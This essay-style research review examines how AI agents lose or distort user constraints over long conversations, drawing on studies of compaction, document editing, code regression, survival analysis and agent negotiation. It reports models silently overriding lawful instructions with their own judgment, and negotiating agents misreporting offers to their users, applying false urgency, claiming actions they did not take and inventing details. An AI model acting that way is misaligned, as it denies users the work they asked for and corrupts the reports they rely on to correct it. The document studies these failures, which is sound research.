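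Restoring a lapsed constraint helps only if it happens before the agent does something it cannot undo. The 0.68 is the chance that all four constraints hold at a given moment, such as when the agent books the room, but the chance that none of them lapses during the 20 turns is still 0.20. If the agent tells the hotel Ana's price limit at turn 8, remembering at turn 9 that the limit was private does not help.

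Attempts at repair can also do damage. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested agents that received complaints about work they had done correctly. In one case, a company had moved its logs to a new server because the supplier had stopped accepting data on the old one. After a notice that the new server was losing some data, MiniMax-M2.7 assumed the old server still worked without checking the incident record, and had a second agent switch the logs back. If false alarms like this destroyed a sound constraint in 2% of turns, the total loss rate in Ana's example would double to 4%. Any one constraint would then hold 83% of the time, and all four would hold 48% of the time.

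### How realistic the assumptions are

Current models sometimes lose instructions in a single step. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave 15 models 145 lawful workplace requests each, such as drafting payment terms that two companies had already negotiated. Thirteen models silently weakened or changed the instructions in 5.8% of cases on average. Claude Fable 5.2 did so in 29.7% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 42.8%.

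These percentages cannot simply replace the 2% in the calculation. AlShikh challenged 65 of the changes made by the Claude models and, in three quarters of cases, got an admission that the model had substituted its own judgment. A model that overrides an instruction for this reason would probably do so again at the next turn, so its failures would not be independent.

The risk also varies from turn to turn. Compaction can remove a constraint that was safe for the previous fifty turns, and an agent with a strict price limit is at risk mainly when the counterpart proposes a higher price. Losses can also happen together. If one bad summary always removed all four of Ana's constraints, the probability that they all survive 20 turns would be 0.67 instead of 0.20.

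The risk may also differ between conversations. Suppose half of all negotiations carry a 4% risk of losing each constraint at each turn and the other half carry none. The average risk at the first turn is still 2%, but all four constraints now survive 20 turns in 52% of negotiations. The average loss rate alone is therefore a poor predictor of how many of Ana's bookings would go wrong.

### Repeated edits to a document

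The document-editing experiment by Laban, Schnabel and Neville, which they call DELEGATE-52, allows a comparison with real losses. The models made 20 edits in pairs that should have cancelled out. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 preserved 75% of the content on average. At a constant rate, this means losing about 1.4% per edit. The table compares the average score of these three models with what a constant rate would predict (in percent):

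| Edits | Content preserved | Constant rate of 1.4% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.1 | 97.2 |
| 6 | 87.9 | 91.8 |
| 10 | 81.8 | 86.7 |
| 14 | 77.7 | 81.9 |
| 20 | 75.2 | 75.2 |

The real losses were faster at the start, at about 2% per edit over the first ten edits and 0.8% over the last ten.

Even these rates describe few individual edits, because most of the loss came in large drops. Laban, Schnabel and Neville counted a critical failure whenever a pair of edits lowered the score by at least ten points. These failures caused 81% to 86% of the three models' total loss. By the end, 38% of Gemini's runs, 50% of Claude's and 55% of GPT-5.4's had at least one. Many documents were therefore nearly intact while others were badly damaged, as in the example of negotiations with unequal risks.

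The slowdown may partly be an effect of the test. Each set of documents had only five to ten pairs of edits, so the researchers repeated some pairs to reach ten. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 preserved 87.1% of the content when it repeated one pair ten times and 66.9% when the pairs varied. Repeating an edit may do less damage because the model has already lost the content that the edit causes it to mishandle. Ana's negotiation is closer to the varied edits, since her agent can make different mistakes on each topic.

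Laban, Schnabel and Neville extended the test to 100 edits by repeating the existing ones. GPT-5.4's score fell from 72.9% after 20 edits to 58.7% after 100. If every 20 edits had removed the same share of the score as the first 20, about 21% would have remained. The loss therefore slowed greatly, but none of the four models in this test reached a stable level.

Short tests poorly predicted the results of long ones. GPT-5 preserved 91.5% of the content after two edits and 48.3% after 20, while Kimi K2.5 preserved 91.1% and 64.1%. The harm from unrelated documents in the context and from longer documents also grew with more edits. Removing the unrelated documents raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.4 points after two edits and by 6.3 points after 20. Each extra 1,000 tokens of document length lowered its score by about 0.7 points after two edits and 3.6 after 20.

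Later sessions never saw the original documents, so errors could disappear only by luck and b was close to zero. A person checking the result might also have missed the damage. Weaker models mostly deleted content, which makes a document visibly shorter, but deletion explained only 22% to 27% of the loss for the two Claude models. The rest was content that was still there but wrong.

Better software around the models might reduce the loss but probably would not eliminate it. *DocOps* (2026) found substantial declines across several combinations of models and agent software when document tasks required agents to track more steps.

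### Code that stops working

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, tested whether models preserve what they have already got right. They gave six models 542 small programming tasks. After the model had written a function, the user made seven more requests, each of which had to leave the earlier behaviour intact. The researchers ran the original tests after every turn. The table shows the average percentage of tests that the code passed, for four of the models:

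| Request | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | DS-R1-Distill-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Write the function | 90.2 | 87.6 | 77.5 | 76.1 |
| 2. Reject invalid inputs | 79.9 | 81.3 | 71.3 | 63.0 |
| 3. Accept numbers written as text | 75.9 | 80.4 | 24.7 | 49.5 |
| 4. Store results for reuse | 75.1 | 78.4 | 47.6 | 47.8 |
| 5. Add a function | 75.1 | 78.5 | 51.4 | 47.8 |
| 6. Turn the code into a class | 74.9 | 78.5 | 56.8 | 47.4 |
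| 7. Add logging and statistics | 74.8 | 78.3 | 49.9 | 47.7 |
| 8. Make the algorithm faster | 72.4 | 75.8 | 51.7 | 31.6 |

Depending on the model, 40% to 73% of the tasks ended with a lower score than they had after the first turn. The losses were uneven. GPT-4o lost 14.3 points in the second and third turns and only 1.1 in the next four, while Llama lost 16.1 in the last turn. The user's requests affected the losses more than the length of the conversation did.

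Ma and colleagues conclude that later turns rarely restore lost behaviour. This holds for most of the models, but DS-R1-Distill-32B's score rose from 24.7% to 56.8% between the third and sixth turns, and Qwen3-32B's from 49.5% to 66.5%. Some of these recoveries may have come from code that failed to run at one turn and ran again at the next, rather than from the model meeting a requirement it had dropped. Both models still finished well below their starting scores.

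Conflicts between new code and earlier requirements caused more failures than forgetting did. The full conversation was in the context at every turn, and when four of the researchers classified 384 failures, they attributed 55.7% to these conflicts and 21.1% to lost context. In the most common conflict, a new check rejected inputs that the function was supposed to accept. Some of these conflicts may come from the test itself, because the user made the same seven requests for every task, even when they didn't suit it. All six models tested are also old.

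An agent can damage a deal in the same way. If Ana also asks for breakfast, her agent might get it by accepting a nonrefundable rate. The agent would have carried out her new request correctly and remembered her earlier one, but not checked whether the two were compatible.

Checking after each turn worked best in this study. Whenever new code passed fewer tests than the previous version, the software rejected it, returned the last version that had passed every test, and let the model try once more. DeepSeek-V3's final score rose from 75.8% to 87.9% and Llama's from 31.6% to 47.3%. A few points of DeepSeek's gain may be chance, because its first answers, written before the check could affect them, also scored 3.5 points higher. Adding a recap of earlier requirements to each request raised DeepSeek's final score only to 80.1% and Llama's to 35.8%. Using both was no better than the check alone.

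The software detected the loss and had a good version to return to. Doing the same for a requirement such as step-free access would be harder, because a booking system would need reliable information about the entrance.

### Measuring time to failure

A final score shows how many constraints were lost but not when. Survival analysis, a set of methods from medical statistics, deals with the time until an event such as a relapse. The hazard is the probability that the event happens at a given step, provided that it has not happened before. The Kaplan–Meier estimate multiplies the chances of getting through each step:

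S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − d_t/n_t)

Here n is the number of cases still under observation just before a step and d is the number that fail at it.

The Kaplan–Meier method also handles cases that end before they fail. Suppose that in 100 negotiations, ten agents break their price limit at turn 10 and 40 others close a deal within it. At turn 20, ten of the remaining 50 agents break their limit. Counting failures gives 20 in 100, which suggests that 80% of limits survive. The Kaplan–Meier estimate is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, because it leaves the 40 agents that closed early out of the risk at turn 20. It assumes that those agents would have had the same later risk as the rest, which may be wrong if difficult counterparts also take longer.

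Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, applied survival analysis to 84,540 runs of an experiment modelled on the marshmallow test for children. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take one marshmallow and stop, or wait. If it waited until the end, it received two. The researchers counted taking one early as a failure. They varied the character each agent played, whether it could see what others did, and whether it had to question itself before deciding.

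On average across these conditions, 17.6% of agents took the marshmallow early, and 6.2% did so at the first step. If agents still waiting had the same chance of taking it at every step, a chance of about 1% would have produced the same total. After the first step, the actual chance averaged about 0.7% per step.

The pattern also differed between models. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a low, nearly flat risk. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-OSS-20B failed mostly at the start, and Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had one period of higher risk early and another late. Someone who restated the goal halfway through would be too late for many of the failures in the second group and might help the third. To allow for such differences, Bogdanov and colleagues fitted a model in which every step has its own baseline risk:

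log(h / (1 − h)) = α_t + X × β

In this formula, h is the hazard at step t, α_t is the baseline for that step, and X × β adds the effects of the model and the experimental conditions. Playing a child instead of an adult multiplied the odds of failure at a step by 8.65, while seeing other agents' choices made almost no difference.

The result is more useful as an example of how to measure failure over time than as evidence of how often agents forget. Nobody told the agents that they had to wait, so one playing a child who craves sweets may give in because it is playing the role well. All eight models are also small or old. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) uses the same approach for models facing adversarial questioning, where giving in is more clearly a failure.

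### Does drift level off?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift in a conversation usually stops growing. They measured how far a model's choice of words departs from that of GPT-4.1, which they used as a stand-in for a model that keeps to the user's goal. If q(y) is the probability that the tested model gives to a possible next word y, and p(y) is the probability that GPT-4.1 gives to it, the divergence is

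D = Σ q(y) × log(q(y) / p(y)), summed over every possible y

This is zero when both models give every word the same probability.

In one task, a model had to keep rewriting a passage as exactly three formal bullet points of limited length over eight turns, while the user asked for a more conversational tone and personal anecdotes. In a second task, the model played a customer who wanted to change a flight or return a purchase. In both tasks, the divergence fluctuated within a limited range instead of growing steadily. Reminders of the goal lowered the simulated customers' average divergence by 6% to 12%.

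Dongre and colleagues explain this with an equation in which drift changes at each turn because of a systematic tendency, random noise and any reminders. To estimate where drift settles, they fitted a straight line to the change from one turn to the next:

D(t+1) − D(t) = c + m × D(t)

If m is negative, a large divergence tends to shrink, and the process settles at −c / m. The repair calculation for Ana's constraints has the same form, since h(t+1) − h(t) = b − (a + b) × h(t). Its slope is −0.22, so the distance to the final level shrinks by 22% each turn.

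The fitted slopes are much steeper and do not show that anything was being repaired. For Llama 3.1 70B without reminders, the slope was −1.05. A slope of −1 means the next divergence does not depend on the current one, which is also what happens if each turn's value varies randomly around an average. High values then tend to be followed by lower ones even though nothing is pulling them back. For Llama 3.1 8B with reminders, the slope was −2.44, which would mean swings that grow from turn to turn. These estimates are very uncertain because an eight-turn conversation has only seven changes. Llama 3.1 70B's estimated level rose with reminders, from 14.8 to 15.7, although the paper describes a consistent fall.

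Divergence can stop growing while performance remains poor. Another model rated how well the simulated customers' replies fitted their goals and character at between 2.7 and 2.9 out of 5, so they seem to have levelled off at a mediocre standard. The agent's replies were fixed in advance in this task, so a customer's mistake could not lead the agent to make one too. That can happen when two agents negotiate with each other.

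The claim that drift levels off may be right for some tasks. Someone who rewrites the same passage at every turn can start again from the original instructions, so an error in one version need not affect the next. Loss continued in the document edits, which lacked this protection, and over repeated compactions. Errors that researchers planted in relay chains usually survived to the end.

Models can depart from the original instructions even when those instructions are still in their context. Ma and colleagues' models could read every earlier request, yet most did not fix what they had broken. Some models that took over from an agent that had drifted from its goal also kept drifting, even though the correct goal was still in the transcript. In both cases, the models' output depended on code already written or shares already bought, and nothing prompted them to compare it with the user's request.

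While Ana's original message is in the context, her agent can compare each new offer with her limit of 180 euros and correct an earlier mistake by rejecting the next bad offer. Once a summary has replaced the message with "around 180", the agent has only the summary to work from, and a longer negotiation makes it no more likely to recover the exact limit.

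## What changes when a person restates the goal

Ana could give her agent the exact limit again by writing "at most 180 euros a night". If a summary has replaced her first message, this restores missing information. In Wang and colleagues' inbox experiment, repeating the instruction after compaction more than halved the number of sessions in which agents deleted emails. If her first message is still in the context, repeating the limit adds no information and can only make it easier for the agent to use.

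### Repeating the whole instruction

Laban and colleagues ran the cleanest test of repetition by adding two kinds of restatement to their experiment with instructions in pieces. In RECAP, the user reveals one piece per message, as in SHARDED, and then sends a final message that lists them all. In SNOWBALL, each message repeats all the earlier pieces and adds a new one. For the problem about Jay's snowballs, RECAP takes six messages and SNOWBALL takes five. In both, only the last message contains all five facts.

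The researchers ran both on code, database queries, tool calls and maths. Answers to these tasks are either right or wrong, so each score is the percentage of conversations that ended in a correct answer.

| Condition | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| FULL: original instruction in one message | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| CONCAT: all the pieces in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| SHARDED: one piece per message | 59.1 | 50.4 |
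| SNOWBALL: earlier pieces repeated every time | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| RECAP: one full restatement at the end | 76.6 | 66.5 |

One restatement at the end recovered 52% of GPT-4o's loss and 44% of GPT-4o mini's. Repeating everything in every message, a method called SNOWBALL, recovered only 18% and 31%. Laban and colleagues put SNOWBALL's benefit at 15% to 20%, which fits GPT-4o but understates the result for GPT-4o mini.

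RECAP's lead comes partly from the test's design. Each conversation is scored on its best answer, and RECAP gives the model one more try after it has already answered with every fact available. Some of those extra tries would have succeeded even if the user had only asked for another attempt, but the experiment had no such condition.

Laban and colleagues consider RECAP unrealistic because a user does not know in advance which message will be the last. An agent's software can often identify when to restate the constraints. Booking a room, for example, is a separate action, so the software could insert Ana's constraints just before it. This would resemble RECAP more than SNOWBALL, but the experiment did not test it.

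Both models are now old, and current ones do better on the same tasks. But repetition still does not always close the gap, as Tack and colleagues found with GPT 5.5 on database queries.

### Why part of the loss remains

At the end of a RECAP conversation, GPT-4o receives the same list of pieces as in CONCAT, yet it solved 76.6% of the tasks in RECAP and 90.9% in CONCAT. The difference must come from the conversation before the list. GPT-4o had failed in 40.9% of its conversations before the restatement, which corrected about 43% of those failures. In fresh conversations, the same lists would have corrected at least 78%, even if the failures included every task that GPT-4o could not solve from a list.

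The 43% is about twice the repair rate of 0.2 used in the calculation for Ana's constraints, but it applies to a complete restatement, not to an agent that happens to reread its instructions.

A fresh conversation has none of the model's earlier answers, but those answers explain only part of the gap. When Li and colleagues blanked out the model's replies and left the user's pieces scattered over several messages, they closed about a seventh of it. RECAP gathers the pieces but leaves the replies in place, and it closed about half. CONCAT gathers the pieces and removes the replies, and it closes nearly all of the gap. The studies used different models and scoring, so the shares are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that the two changes work best together.

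In real conversations, models also sometimes stick to an earlier reply despite a clear correction. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* describes a user who asked for code that used UMAP, a method for plotting complex data, and later wrote "use t-SNE instead". The model switched to t-SNE but kept a UMAP setting, which caused a bug. A language model checked 729 replies by GPT-5.2 and flagged 14.3% of them for errors or habits carried over from earlier replies. The most common problem was that GPT-5.2 kept its earlier approach after the user had corrected it or added details.

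The researchers then replaced GPT-5.2's earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and had it answer again. All 96 of the carried-over errors they retested disappeared. This is almost true by definition, because the model had no earlier replies to carry errors over from, but it does show that length alone did not produce these errors.

Someone who wants to restate a goal may therefore do better to state it in a new conversation. Liu, Zhu and colleagues tested a mediator that applies this principle by rewriting the conversation as one complete request. On the same four tasks, it recovered 61% of GPT-4o mini's loss, compared with 44% for RECAP. *SeDT* (2026), which compares several such methods, points out that the mediator needs examples from earlier conversations and two or three extra model calls for each answer. A new conversation also discards anything useful the model has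 worked out, and Ana's agent cannot start again with the hotel's agent because the hotel's agent still has the old transcript.

Restatement can also change what an agent finds. Handa and Azad repeated RECAP and SNOWBALL with models that answer questions from a document collection, where the restated text also becomes a search query. Both kinds of restatement could recover the whole loss when the search method first used a language model to pick out names or keywords, but that loss was only 2 to 5 points out of 100. With other search methods, the recovery was partial. A simple keyword search found 45.6% of the relevant passages from the original question but 18.6% from a list of its clues, so repeating the clues would also repeat the wording that made the search fail.

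Training may help more than restating the goal. In *Found in Conversation*, training models to wait for missing information recovered 75% to 100% of the performance they had lost on maths, although the smallest model became worse at answering complete instructions. The models also improved on tool calls with a few dozen further examples, and on database queries with 96 to 201.

### A user who takes part in the negotiation

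While her agent negotiates, Ana could do more than repeat the goal. She could also answer the agent's questions, ask for a better price or turn down an offer. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, measured what this kind of involvement changes. In their test, PRESENT, eight models played each of seven games 100 times with a user and 100 times without one, for a total of 11,200 negotiations.

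In three of the games, the agents haggle over the price of a bicycle, a used car or some other single item. In the others, they split $100, agree on an engineer's pay and contract length, or divide a set of objects that each side values differently. The two agents always use the same model, and both get nothing if they don't reach a deal.

When an agent works without a user, its prompt contains the preferences it should represent, and it negotiates alone. When it works with a user, it has to ask for those preferences. It consults the user before the negotiation starts, can ask the user private questions at any turn, and needs the user's consent to close a deal. The user, played by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, never sees the messages between the two agents. The other side's agent always works without a user.

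Pan and colleagues also tried two less active users. A passive user answers every question with something like "I'll leave it to you", and an opening-only user takes part in the first consultation and is passive afterwards. The table compares payouts with those of agents that had no user and shows how often an agent misled or pressured its own user.

| User | Change in payout | Negotiations with misconduct toward the user |
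|---|---|---|
| Passive | −0.3% | 8.6% |
| Active only at the start | +7.0% | 8.8% |
| Active throughout | +13.7% | 14.3% |

An active user improved results by nearly 14% on average, and the first consultation accounted for about half of that. The gain was 36% when the agents haggled over a single item and 26% when they split $100, but only 1% in the used car game. There was no significant gain in the two games about dividing objects, where a good result depends on finding trades that suit both sides, and a firmer position does not help with that.

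Agents with a user bargained more firmly. They opened with more demanding offers on average, conceded less at a time and made 5.0 offers per negotiation instead of 2.9. Across all conditions, more demanding opening offers went with higher payouts.

Some of the gain may come from the user's advice. The user was a capable model that could suggest a strategy as well as state its preferences. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, gained the most from having a user (19.0%), while the stronger Claude Sonnet 5 gained 1.7%, which could be chance. Not all human users would give such good advice.

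### Bargaining and memory

The higher payouts do not show that a user helps an agent remember its goal. The agents without a user had the preferences in their prompt throughout. The agents with a user learned the preferences through conversation, so they had more opportunity to lose them, but they still earned more. The preferences also did not change, and most negotiations were short. A payout measures how good the deal was, and an agent can get a bad deal while following every instruction it has.

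PRESENT's closest measure of lost facts is its count of false statements to the counterpart about the state of the negotiation. One agent, for instance, wrote that the other side had raised its offer by $1,000 when the offer had gone from $10,800 to $11,000. The user's involvement raised the share of negotiations with such statements from 1.7% to 3.6%.

Agents representing a user also changed the user's wishes when passing them on. One user described a price as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", and the agent told the counterpart that it was "non-negotiable". The share of negotiations in which an agent presented a flexible preference as fixed rose from 2.9% to 17.4%. The opposite happened to Ana's price limit, which was fixed until the summary made it flexible. Agents might overstate a preference as a bargaining tactic, but doing so had almost no relationship with payout.

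### Misconduct toward both sides

Pan and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, check the transcripts for several kinds of misconduct. The kinds directed at the counterpart were false statements about the negotiation, invented urgency and terms outside the scope of the game. At least one of these occurred in 2.6% of negotiations without a user and 5.5% of those with one.

Negotiations with a user were longer, which gave agents more chances to go wrong. Controlling for length in a statistical model shrank the difference from 2.9 to 2.0 percentage points, so length explains about a third of it. Misconduct became more common as negotiations got longer, and the increase was steeper when the agent had a user.

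An agent could misreport the negotiation to its user, claim to have done something it had not, or press the user for a decision with false urgency. At least one of these occurred in 14.3% of the negotiations with an active user. Misreporting was by far the most common. In one case, an agent urged its user to accept a price, claiming that the seller would not go lower, though the seller had never said so.

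Claude Haiku 4.5 misled or pressured its user in half of its negotiations, while GPT-5.6 Terra did so in 1.6%. Without Haiku, the average would be 9.2% instead of 14.3%. GPT-5.6 Terra also played the user, so as the agent it was talking to a copy of itself, which may have made misunderstandings rarer.

The 14.3% figure has no equivalent in the negotiations without a user, because there the agent does not talk to its principal and so cannot mislead them. Such an agent would still have to report the deal to its principal afterwards, but PRESENT does not include that report. The results therefore do not show that agents are more honest with principals who are absent from the negotiation.

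The passive user better shows the effect of a user's presence alone. It contributed nothing useful and earned nothing extra, but agents still misled or pressured it in 8.6% of negotiations. In one, the agent told its user it would make a counteroffer, accepted the other side's proposal instead, and then blamed "the system". Misconduct did not raise payouts either, so it is hard to explain as a strategy.

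Misreporting is the most serious of these problems for a principal who wants to correct her agent. Ana can restate her limit when she hears that the hotel wants 189 euros, but she has no reason to do so if her agent reports that the price is within her budget. She could check the report if she saw the hotel agent's messages, but in PRESENT the user could not see the other agent's messages.

### Reminders at intervals

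Restating a goal takes effort, so it matters whether one clear statement at the start works as well as regular reminders. Liu, Zheng and colleagues compared the two in a small study, *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, which tested whether a chatbot gradually comes to endorse a user's unfounded beliefs over 12 turns.

The study used nine invented users, each in three conversations, for 27 in all. One of the three used "periodic grounding", a prompt repeated during the conversation to keep the model from going along with unsupported claims. Another gave the model a single instruction about a safety-minded role, and the third had no intervention. Two OpenAI models then rated how far the chatbot had confirmed the user's beliefs, on a scale from −1 to 4.

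Periodic grounding lowered the rating by 0.55 points compared with no intervention. It differed from the single instruction by only 0.03 points, with an uncertainty range from 0.20 points in favour of grounding to 0.18 against it. Repeated prompts may therefore have no advantage over a single one in conversations of this length, but nine invented users are too few to rule out a modest advantage.

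The researchers removed the prompts from the transcripts before the models rated them. A simple test still identified the version from the chatbot's wording in 56% of cases, compared with 33% by guessing, so the ratings were not fully blind. The scale measures agreement with unfounded beliefs, so a chatbot could score well on it while ignoring a price limit.

In a longer experiment by Leins and colleagues, repeated private reminders slowed agents' drift from their role over 28-turn conversations. However, Shekkizhar and colleagues' role refresh did not fix echoing.

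### Agents left to talk to each other

Researchers and companies have also described agents that talked to each other for hours with little or no human involvement. These accounts can show that a failure happens outside designed tests, and sometimes what triggered it. They cannot show how common the failure is, because their writers choose striking episodes. They also cannot show that a person would have prevented it, because nobody ran the same conversation with a person in it.

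Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small office shop run by a Claude agent called Claudius. In the second phase, Anthropic added another agent, Seymour Cash, as the shop's chief executive. Cash was supposed to set targets and stop Claudius from giving away too much, and the two reported to each other in a chat channel. Staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find that the agents had talked all night and moved from business to "eternal transcendence". In the published extract, the agents congratulate each other more extravagantly with each message, and neither returns to the subject of the shop.

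Both agents ran on the same model, so each was likely to continue the other's style, which may have made this worse. Anthropic compares the episode with an earlier finding that Claude models tend to drift toward spiritual subjects. Stronger prompts eventually stopped the night-time conversations, which suggests that standing instructions can partly replace human intervention. Anthropic does not say how often the drift occurred before or after the change.

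The same pair also lost sight of a limit's purpose while appearing to follow it. After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Cash approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused. A check on discounts alone would have missed that refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Both cost the shop the full price of an item, while a discount costs only part of it.

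People can correct agents, but they can also cause losses by misleading an agent that doesn't check what it is told. During a staff vote on a name for the chief executive agent, an employee named Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague claimed without evidence that a whole part of the company had voted for that name, and Claudius accepted the claim. When the colleague then proposed changing it to "Big Mihir", Claudius confused naming the agent with choosing a chief executive and announced that Mihir had been elected to the job. The project's overseers had to intervene and give the job to Cash, as they had planned.

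*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, reports a two-week study in which twenty researchers tried to make agents fail. The agents ran continuously on OpenClaw, the same software that deleted Summer Yue's emails, and talked to people and each other on the chat service Discord. In one test, a researcher asked an agent called Ash to compare notes with another, Flux. Flux mistook its own earlier messages, which carried its user name, for messages from a second copy of itself, and began posting its source code publicly to compare with the supposed copy. Ash recognized the mistake but did not intervene, and Flux realized its mistake after about six minutes.

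Flux had lost track of who had written which message. Luo and Laban's "self" and "partner" labels address the same weakness, and a person in the channel could have corrected the mistake in one sentence.

In another test, a researcher told the two agents to answer each other's messages with a thought and a further question. They continued for about an hour. They started with a question about how agents coordinate, then moved on to a project of their own, designing a coordination protocol. Flux also set up a task to check for new messages from Ash indefinitely. Then both agents stopped without human help.

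This is weaker evidence of a lost goal than it seems. The researcher had given the agents no end point and no task beyond replying, so they had little to drift from. A person had also started the exchange on purpose. In an earlier incident, the agents' owner shut Flux down in alarm at what looked like an endless loop, but it later emerged that a user had been prompting the agents every few messages.

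Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had a clearer goal and went much better. Claude agents traded belongings on behalf of 69 employees over a week. Each employee gave instructions in one interview of less than ten minutes, and nobody could intervene after trading began. In the version that led to real exchanges, the agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. One employee, Rowan, had asked for an agent that bargained like an exasperated cowboy, and his agent was still doing so when it agreed to buy a folding bicycle for $65. An instruction given once can evidently last through a short negotiation.

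Facts were sometimes lost. One employee's agent offered a free day with her dog, and its discussion with another employee's agent became surprisingly long. One of the agents explained a delay by saying that life had been busy because of a move to a new home, and added a remark about a chair. Anthropic describes details like these as invented and suspects that Claude was playing a human on the internet instead of an agent acting for one. The day with the dog went ahead, so the invented details did no harm, but the other agent could not tell them from real information about its counterpart.

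The employees' satisfaction is a poor guide to how much else went wrong. In two parallel versions, Anthropic gave some of them a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. Across all the versions, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and bought it for $2.45 less. Yet participants rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 out of 7 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. People who did not notice a worse price would probably not notice that their agent had forgotten a minor wish, and so would have no reason to repeat it.
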